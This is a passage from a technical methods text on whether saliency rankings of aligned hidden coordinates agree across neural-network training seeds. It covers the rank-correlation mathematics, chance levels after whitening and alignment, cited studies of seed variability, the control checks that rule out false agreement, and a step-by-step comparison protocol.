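After a random rotation, rank agreement depends almost entirely on the cosine between the two gradients. Each coordinate's two gradient values, scaled to a variance of one, then behave like normally distributed numbers x and y whose correlation c equals that cosine. The probability that x and y have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, which gives the following rank correlations.

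1. For Kendall's correlation, take two coordinates and compare x₁ − x₂ with y₁ − y₂. These differences also have correlation c, so the probability of the same order minus that of opposite orders is (2/π) arcsin(c). For c = 0.8, this is 0.59.
2. Spearman's correlation is three times the same quantity for x₁ − x₂ and y₁ − y₃. These differences share only one coordinate, so their correlation is c/2, and the result is (6/π) arcsin(c/2). For c = 0.8, this is 0.79.
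3. For magnitudes, the average of |x||y| is (2/π)(√(1 − c²) + c arcsin(c)), which is 0.854 for c = 0.8. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 2/π = 0.637, and dividing by the variance of a magnitude, 1 − 2/π = 0.363, gives an ordinary correlation of 0.60.

The rank correlation of the magnitudes is even lower, about 0.50. The table gives all these measures for several cosines, and the last two columns were calculated numerically.

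| Cosine | Spearman, signed | Kendall, signed | Correlation of magnitudes | Spearman of magnitudes | Top-50 Jaccard by magnitude, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Two runs whose gradients have a cosine of 0.8 would thus share only about 25 of their top 50 coordinates, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. Someone who saw only that index might conclude that alignment had failed.

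Taking absolute values lowers agreement here but raised it in the 2018 experiments. There, the saliency maps of a trained and a randomised network shared a factor, pixel brightness, which affects magnitudes but not signs. Aligned gradients have no common factor of this kind, so dropping their signs only discards information.

If the shared axes have no particular meaning, rank agreement is a noisier version of the cosine, so the cosine is the better measure. A ranking adds information only when the individual axes are of interest, for example because ZCA whitening has kept them close to the reference network's units.

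### Disagreement about pixels

Studies of pixel scores show how much seeds can disagree when hidden coordinates play no part.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset and computed saliency maps for the same images. Their 30 ResNet-18 networks for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. Their signal-to-noise ratio for each image was the length of the average map divided by the length of the map of standard deviations. For plain gradients, this ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 in every setting, so the variation between seeds was about twice as large as the part that all seeds shared.

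This ratio, s, also gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the maps of two seeds. Each map is the average map plus a deviation, and the deviations of two seeds are independent, so the average dot product of two maps is the squared length of the average map. The average squared length of a single map is the squared length of the average map plus the average squared length of a deviation. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives s²/(1 + s²). The table gives this estimate for the ResNet-18 networks.

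| Saliency method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Estimated cosine between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around each image. GradCAM, the only method with ratios above 1, multiplies each channel of a convolutional layer by that channel's average gradient and adds up the results. That sum does not depend on the coordinates used for the channels, so alignment would not change GradCAM maps, just as it would not change pixel gradients.

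These differences between seeds reflect differences in the functions the networks compute. Starting all networks from the same initial weights raised the average ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so random choices during training also matter a lot. The ratio was lower in deeper networks and higher in wider ones. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging maps over many networks, which increases the ratio in proportion to the square root of the number of networks, or 5.5-fold for 30 networks.

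GradCAM's high ratio at the top layer gives some reason to hope that saliency rankings of hidden coordinates will agree across seeds. A pixel gradient depends on every layer, but the gradient at a late layer depends only on the few layers after it, so two runs have fewer places to differ. However, part of GradCAM's advantage probably comes from its low resolution and from averaging over positions, and the study does not separate these effects.

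Coarser items also tend to be more reproducible in other work. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) sums GradCAM scores within image regions and correlates these regional scores between models. The correlations stayed stable when the models were retrained with new seeds, even though individual saliency maps can change.

### A routing solver and a gene network

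In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) trained six versions of a network that plans delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. Afifi trained each version with four seeds and used gradients to rank the customers by their influence on each choice. Pairs of seeds agreed on the most influential customer 50% to 52% of the time, and their top-three lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.51 to 0.52. This agreement is far above chance (about 2% for the top customer) but too low for a dispatcher to trust a single network's explanation.

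The seeds agreed better about which kind of constraint mattered most, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, with matches between 63% and 99% of the time depending on the version. Afifi attributes the disagreement about customers to near-ties, since many customers have similar scores and the solver often has two almost equally good options. This is plausible, but agreement about customers is surprisingly similar for all six versions and for other saliency methods. Such a pattern could also arise if two solvers had already chosen different routes and so faced different decisions at the same step. Comparing seeds on identical partial routes, and plotting agreement against the gap between the top two scores, would distinguish the explanations.

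Some rankings are much more stable across seeds. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes by their importance in networks trained on data about interferon beta, an immune signal. With ordinary integrated gradients and one map of known gene interactions, a gene's percentile rank had a typical standard deviation across seeds of about 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.278 for random rankings. If each rank is a stable value plus independent noise, a standard deviation of 0.10 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two seeds. Disagreement between seeds is therefore common, but its extent depends on the task, the items being ranked and the saliency method.

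### Why correlated features have no stable ranking

When two input features carry nearly the same information, a network can rely on either, and the seed may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a feature has a higher score than another in some model, the ranking for that model puts it higher.
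- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model, whatever the seed.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in some order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features j and k, one training run scores j higher and another scores k higher. This assumption is called the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

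1. A complete ranking puts either j or k first. Suppose it puts j first.
2. A stable ranking then puts j first for every run.
3. In the second run, k has the higher score, so a faithful ranking puts k first.
4. This contradicts step 2. If the ranking puts k first instead, the first run gives the same contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so their argument that the assumption usually holds is more informative. If two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data, swapping them turns any model into an equally accurate one with their scores exchanged. A training algorithm without a built-in preference produces both versions equally often, so either feature is equally likely to rank above the other.

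They tested this on a dataset with 30 measurements of breast tumours, using SHAP scores. The table shows the share of feature pairs that changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. It also shows how often the largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places. XGBoost builds its predictions from many small decision trees.

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Perimeter and area swapped |
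|---|---|---|
| Neural network, retrained | 87% | 40% |
| Neural network fixed, SHAP repeated | 11% | 0% |
| XGBoost, retrained | 37% | 48% |

Random error in the SHAP calculation therefore explains little of the neural networks' instability. On average, a pair of features changed order in 28% of comparisons between networks. If two rankings disagree on 28% of pairs, Kendall's correlation is 1 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.44.

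These figures probably overstate the effect of the seed, because the seed also determined which patients were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed for XGBoost, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

A pair is unstable only if its two measurements are correlated and similarly important. Two other measurements correlated at 0.82 but changed places only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important.

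Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness by averaging the scores over many models and reporting features as tied when the average cannot separate them. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of swaps below 1%. For perimeter and area, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the study had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably contained the same ones.

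The theorem also applies to aligned hidden coordinates. Whitening makes these uncorrelated, which removes one common reason for swaps, but the proof requires only that two runs rank a pair in opposite orders, and this will still happen with coordinates of similar importance. Such pairs may be common after alignment, because arbitrary axes tend to spread importance evenly. For example, if the whitened gradients vary equally in 50 directions of a wide layer and the axes are random, the root-mean-square gradient over many inputs varies by only about 10% from one coordinate to another. Small differences between runs can then reorder many coordinates.

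### Telling the causes apart

Saliency rankings from two seeds can disagree because the coordinates are mismatched, because the networks compute different functions, or because some scores are nearly tied, and each cause requires a different check.

To test for mismatched coordinates, a researcher can adapt Kim's approach as a control for alignment on a single network. The researcher applies a random invertible map to one hidden layer, compensates for it in the next layer's weights, and aligns the altered network with the original. Both networks compute the same function, so the aligned gradients should match exactly. Any shortfall is due to errors in the procedure, such as too few inputs or too large an ε in the whitening. Low agreement between seeds is uninformative if the procedure fails this control, and even a procedure that passes may not find the best alignment between two different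 runs.

If the control succeeds, the cosine between aligned gradients helps distinguish the other two causes. A low cosine on new inputs suggests that the runs use their features differently or do not share them. A high cosine with a low top-k overlap suggests near-ties, or a few strong coordinates among many weak ones that are unrelated across runs. Pixel gradients are a second check on whether the functions differ, but they also reflect differences between the earlier layers.

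The test that Caraker and colleagues use for input features also suits aligned coordinates with nearly equal scores. It takes the difference between two coordinates' scores in each of M runs and divides the mean difference by s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the result is below 1.96 in absolute value, the runs are not enough to establish which coordinate matters more. For example, if the scores average 1.0 and 0.9 across five seeds and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the result is only 0.1/(0.3/√5) = 0.75. With the same averages and spread, it would take about 35 seeds to reach 1.96.

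Ranking groups is often better than training that many networks. In Afifi's work, rankings agreed more across seeds for kinds of constraint than for customers, and hidden coordinates can be grouped in a similar way. Ranking groups avoids near-ties inside a group. It also avoids part of the arbitrary choice of axes, because the sum of squared gradients over a group does not depend on how the axes are oriented within it.

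## How can alignment create agreement that is not there?

Alignment creates false agreement when it has too many adjustable parameters for the number of inputs. For two layers of 512 units, the two whitening transforms and the rotation have about 393,000 parameters in total. With few enough inputs, the alignment can match any two networks perfectly. Using more inputs reduces the problem, but some kinds of false agreement remain with any number of inputs.

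### Too few inputs make any two networks match

The activations of a two-unit layer on three inputs form a triangle. Whitening turns every triangle into an equilateral triangle of the same size, and a rotation or reflection can place one equilateral triangle exactly on another. Two-unit layers from unrelated networks would therefore align perfectly on any three inputs.

The same happens in a layer of d units whenever the number of inputs n is at most d + 1. The proof assumes that the inputs are in general position, which here means their centred activations span n − 1 directions, the maximum for n centred points.

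1. Let H be a run's centred activation matrix and S = HᵀH/n its covariance. If n is less than d + 1, some directions have no variance and whitening has to skip them. It then uses the pseudo-inverse S⁺, which inverts S only along the directions that do vary, so Z = H(S⁺)^(1/2).
2. The inner products between the whitened inputs are ZZᵀ = HS⁺Hᵀ = nP, where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of H.
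3. Each column of H has n entries that sum to zero. All such columns together form a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the columns of H span all of it. So P = I − J/n, where J is the n-by-n matrix of ones.
4. Therefore ZZᵀ = nI − J. Every input has an inner product of n − 1 with itself and −1 with every other input.

The formula no longer contains the activations, so Z_aZ_aᵀ = Z_bZ_bᵀ for any two networks, even if they received different inputs. Two sets of points with the same inner products have the same lengths and angles, so some orthogonal matrix Q gives Z_aQ = Z_b exactly, and Procrustes alignment finds it.

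Kornblith and colleagues prove that any similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same result for every representation at least as wide as the number of inputs, so switching to another such measure does not avoid the problem. Many programs also hide it by adding a tiny constant to the variances, so the whitening runs without an error message and the alignment comes out almost perfect.

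### The chance level with more inputs

With more than d + 1 inputs, unrelated networks no longer match perfectly, but they still match better than zero. The squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of the product P_aP_b of the two runs' projections, as Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, explain, so their sum is tr(P_aP_b). Now suppose a researcher destroys any real relationship by shuffling run b's inputs at random. Averaged over all shuffles, P_b must treat every input alike, so it is a multiple of I − J/n. Its trace is d and that of I − J/n is n − 1, so the multiple is d/(n − 1). The expected value of tr(P_aP_b) is then d²/(n − 1), and dividing by d gives

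expected mean squared canonical correlation = d/(n − 1).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the same level for independent activations whose true covariance is the identity.

For d = 512 and n = 5,000, the chance level is 0.10. The average correlation after alignment is not squared, so its chance level is higher. When d and n are both large, the canonical correlations of independent data follow the Wachter distribution, and their average is (sin θ − θ cos θ)/(πγ), where γ = d/(n − 1) and θ is the angle whose cosine is 1 − 2γ. The table gives chance levels for 512 units.

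| Inputs | Mean squared canonical correlation | Average correlation after alignment | Largest canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

An average correlation of 0.3 on 5,000 fitting inputs is therefore almost no evidence of agreement. These chance levels also assume independent inputs. Tokens from the same document or positions in the same image resemble each other, so 5,000 tokens from 50 documents provide less information than 5,000 separate documents would, and the true chance level is higher.

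Williams and colleagues observed the effect in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the ratio of inputs to units and measured the distance between the networks under several kinds of alignment. The distance settled with relatively few inputs when the alignment could only reorder units, and it needed the most inputs when the alignment could be any linear map. When they treated every filter at every position as a separate unit, the distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole test set, which means that the smaller samples made the networks look too similar. Repeating an alignment with more and more inputs is a simple check for this.

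Chance levels can also distort comparisons between layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained from different initializations, matching each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. Matching by average canonical correlation found the corresponding layer only 1.4% of the time, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, whereas matching by linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time. Differences in width probably explain much of this failure, because a wider layer has a higher chance level and is therefore more likely to be chosen as the match. In transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure identified corresponding layers reasonably well.

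A much-discussed conclusion is that the representations of different models become more alike as the models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, most of this trend disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, though models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. Part of the inflation in the scores came from searching for the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Comparing only corresponding layers, which is natural for two seeds, avoids the search.

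### Directions with very little variance

Whitening gives a direction that contains mostly noise the same variance as every other direction. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* warns that trained networks often have many such noisy directions and that they can produce spuriously high canonical correlations. Each additional noisy direction makes it easier for the alignment to match representations by chance.

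The variances are also hard to estimate. If 512 directions all have a true variance of 1, their estimated variances from 1,000 inputs range from about 0.08 to 2.9. Whitening divides the direction with the smallest estimate by √0.08, or 0.28, so on new inputs that direction has a standard deviation of about 3.5 instead of 1. With 5,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 1.5. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe the same problem in classifiers trained on whitened activations, and find it worst when the number of dimensions is close to the number of inputs.

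There are several remedies, each with a cost.

- **An eigenvalue cutoff or prior PCA** keeps only the strongest principal directions and whitens those. Keeping 50 of 512 directions lowers the chance level for the mean squared correlation at 5,000 inputs from 0.10 to 0.01.
- **A ridge term**, the small constant ε added to the variances, leaves a direction of variance λ with a variance of λ/(λ + ε) instead of 1, so directions far below ε almost vanish. Partial whitening works in a similar way.
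- **Shrinkage** corrects each estimated variance separately for sampling error and leaves the principal directions as they are. Holstege and colleagues use a version by Ledoit and Wolf.

A cutoff makes the result depend on how strongly each run represents its features. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) makes this point about a popular rule that keeps the directions carrying 99% of the variance. If two runs share a feature but one represents it ten times as strongly, the cutoff may keep it in that run and drop it in the other. A cutoff also doesn't guarantee a useful score. In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, the 99% rule raised accuracy only to 10–15%, and no other threshold they tried revealed the layer structure.

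The choice of cutoff or ε should not depend on how well the two runs agree afterwards, because trying many values and keeping the one that gives the best agreement is another way to fit noise. It is safer to test each value on each run separately, by whitening inputs that were not used to estimate the covariance and checking that every retained direction has a variance close to the intended value.

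### Directions missing from the fitting data

The fit leaves Q arbitrary along directions absent from the fitting inputs' activations, which matters if a saliency score depends on those directions. For example, if a researcher aligns two digit classifiers using only images of 0 to 4 and then compares saliency scores for a 9, the gradient for the 9 may point largely along directions where Q is arbitrary.

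Whitening multiplies the gradient by the square root of the covariance, which is zero along an unused direction, so the part of the gradient along that direction disappears. Two runs that differ only in how they recognise a 9 could then appear to agree perfectly. Without whitening, the arbitrary part of Q rotates that part of the gradient at random, which usually creates false disagreement.

A researcher can measure the risk by computing the share of each gradient's squared length that lies outside the span of the activations used to fit the alignment. If that share is not negligible, the best solution is to fit the alignment on more varied data.

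A second check is to randomise the undetermined part of Q and repeat the comparison, as *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* did with its digit classifiers. This is easy to get wrong. The study's first version of the check held the wrong part of the map fixed, and only a direct numerical test revealed the error. Once this was corrected, randomising had no effect after neural collapse, when the networks used 45 to 50 directions. Before collapse they used 105 to 138, so a result from one stage of training need not hold at another.

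### Saliency can agree when the features do not

If two networks give the same outputs, their aligned gradients must match in the last hidden layer, even when most of their features are unrelated. Using more inputs does not prevent this kind of false agreement.

Let y be the centred score for one class on all fitting inputs, and suppose both networks compute it linearly from their whitened activations, so that y = Z_aw_a = Z_bw_b. The vectors w_a and w_b are then the whitened gradients. With C = Z_aᵀZ_b/n,

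Cw_b = Z_aᵀy/n = w_a.

Both gradients have the same length, the standard deviation of y, so C maps w_b to w_a without shortening it. The singular values of C are the canonical correlations, which never exceed 1, so only directions with a canonical correlation of exactly 1 keep their length. Q acts the same as C on those directions, so Qw_b = w_a and Qᵀw_a = w_b, and the aligned gradients are identical.

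Suppose two layers of 512 units share ten class scores and nothing else. After alignment, the saliency rankings for all ten classes would agree perfectly, but the aligned coordinates would correlate at only about 10/512, or 0.02, on average. Coordinate 17 could rank first in both runs while measuring largely different things in each. Computing the gradients on new inputs would not reveal this difference, because the gradient of a linear readout is the same for every input.

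Real seeds produce similar but not identical outputs, so their gradients match less exactly. Rank agreement in this layer still largely repeats information in the outputs. The remedy is to report each coordinate's correlation across runs, measured on new inputs, next to its saliency rank. A shared high rank is evidence of a shared feature only if that correlation is also high.

### Controls and what they rule out

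Each control in the table tests a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Fit on some inputs, measure on others | The map has fitted noise |
| Shuffle the pairing of inputs | Any two layers of this width would score as high |
| Compare with untrained networks | The score comes from the inputs and architecture, not from learning |
| Change the reference run | The result depends on one run's axes |
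| Rotate without whitening | The agreement exists only in weak directions |
| Use a score that needs no alignment | The fitted map has created the agreement |

The most important check is **held-out alignment**, which fits Q on one set of inputs and measures the correlation on another. For unrelated networks, the average correlation on new inputs is close to zero whatever the layer's width. For related networks, the fitting inputs overestimate the agreement because Q also fits their noise. New inputs usually underestimate it slightly because that noise has moved Q away from the best rotation, so the true agreement normally lies between the two values. Li and Ni measured their correlation of 0.813 on new images. The split must keep related inputs together, since separating neighbouring tokens or two crops of one photograph would let noise leak between the sets.

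**Shuffling** one run's inputs, so that they no longer match the other run's, and repeating every step gives the chance level for the whole procedure, including any cutoff and any search over layers. If b of K shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, Gröger and colleagues compute the p-value as p = (1 + b)/(K + 1), so 999 shuffles that all score lower give p = 0.001. Shuffling should move whole documents or images, because moving single tokens also destroys the similarity within each document and makes the chance level too low. In a classifier, shuffling only within each class is a stricter test. If this hardly lowers the score, the two runs' representations share little beyond class information.

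Comparing against untrained networks matters because some agreement requires no learning. Before its nonlinearity, a first layer as wide as the input is usually an invertible linear map of that input, even with random weights. Whitening and Procrustes alignment would match two such layers perfectly, even on new inputs, and the match would vanish after shuffling. Only a comparison with untrained networks would show that training had contributed nothing. Two trained runs should therefore agree more with each other than two untrained runs do, and more than a trained run does with an untrained one.

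Rotation without whitening is less affected by weak directions. Its chance level also rises with width, but it depends mainly on how many directions carry substantial variance. In the collapsed digit classifiers, the effective number of such directions was about 8 out of 512. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated layers like these would have a linear CKA of about 0.008, compared with a mean squared canonical correlation of 0.51 for unrelated layers whitened in all 512 directions.

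**Scores without alignment** include CKA, the correlation between the two runs' pairwise distances, and the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two runs. Neighbour overlap has a particularly low chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or 0.002 for ten neighbours among 5,000 inputs. If these scores are near chance while the aligned correlation is high, the alignment may have created the agreement, although the scores can also be lower because the runs differ by a stretch that whitening correctly removes.

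### A protocol for comparing saliency across seeds

1. Choose the layer, saliency method, agreement measure and reference run before looking at any results. Train at least five seeds if possible.
2. Divide the inputs into fitting, tuning and test sets, keeping related inputs together. The fitting set should contain many times more inputs than the number of directions to be whitened.
3. On the fitting set, estimate each run's mean and covariance. Use the tuning set to choose the cutoff or ε, then fit Q on the fitting set and freeze every map.
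4. Apply the frozen maps to the test activations and record each coordinate's correlation with the reference run.
5. Compute gradients on the test inputs in each run's own coordinates. Transform them with the same fitted maps, multiplying by the square root of the stabilised covariance and then by Qᵀ. If a cutoff removed some directions, remove them from the gradients too, and report how much of each gradient this discards.
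6. Only then take absolute values, average over inputs and rank the coordinates.
7. Report rank agreement before alignment, after alignment and after alignment with shuffled pairing, along with the cosine between the aligned gradients and the agreement between two halves of the test set within one run.
8. Repeat the analysis with another reference run, without whitening and with untrained networks.

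The test set must not influence any step before the final measurement, not even the subtraction of an average. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, an early version of the identification test subtracted an average that included the fingerprint under test. Distances to the correct template were between 0.0000 and 0.0001, but rose to between 0.004 and 0.028 after the correction. The study's conclusion still held, but a less clear-cut result might not have.

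Uncertainty should reflect the number of seeds, not the number of pairs. Five seeds form ten pairs, but each seed appears in four of them, so one unusual seed changes four results at once. Suppose four seeds agree with each other at 0.6 and the fifth agrees with each of them at 0.2. The average over the ten pairs is 0.44. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.07, which is too small because all four low values come from the same seed.

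The jackknife, which Kornblith and colleagues also use, instead leaves out one seed at a time and recomputes the average. Here the average is 0.6 without the unusual seed and 0.4 without any one of the others. With M seeds, the squared standard error is (M − 1)/M times the sum of squared deviations of these averages from their mean. The standard error is therefore 0.16, more than twice as large.

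The same principle applies to testing whether seeds from one training recipe agree more than seeds from another. The researcher should shuffle the recipe labels of whole seeds and recompute the agreement for all pairs each time. Similarly, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys, avoided shuffling single entries when comparing tables of pairwise similarities, because that destroys the structure of the table and makes chance agreement look implausibly low. With five seeds per recipe, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, which is enough for a meaningful test. Adding more inputs or pairs cannot make up for having only two or three seeds.
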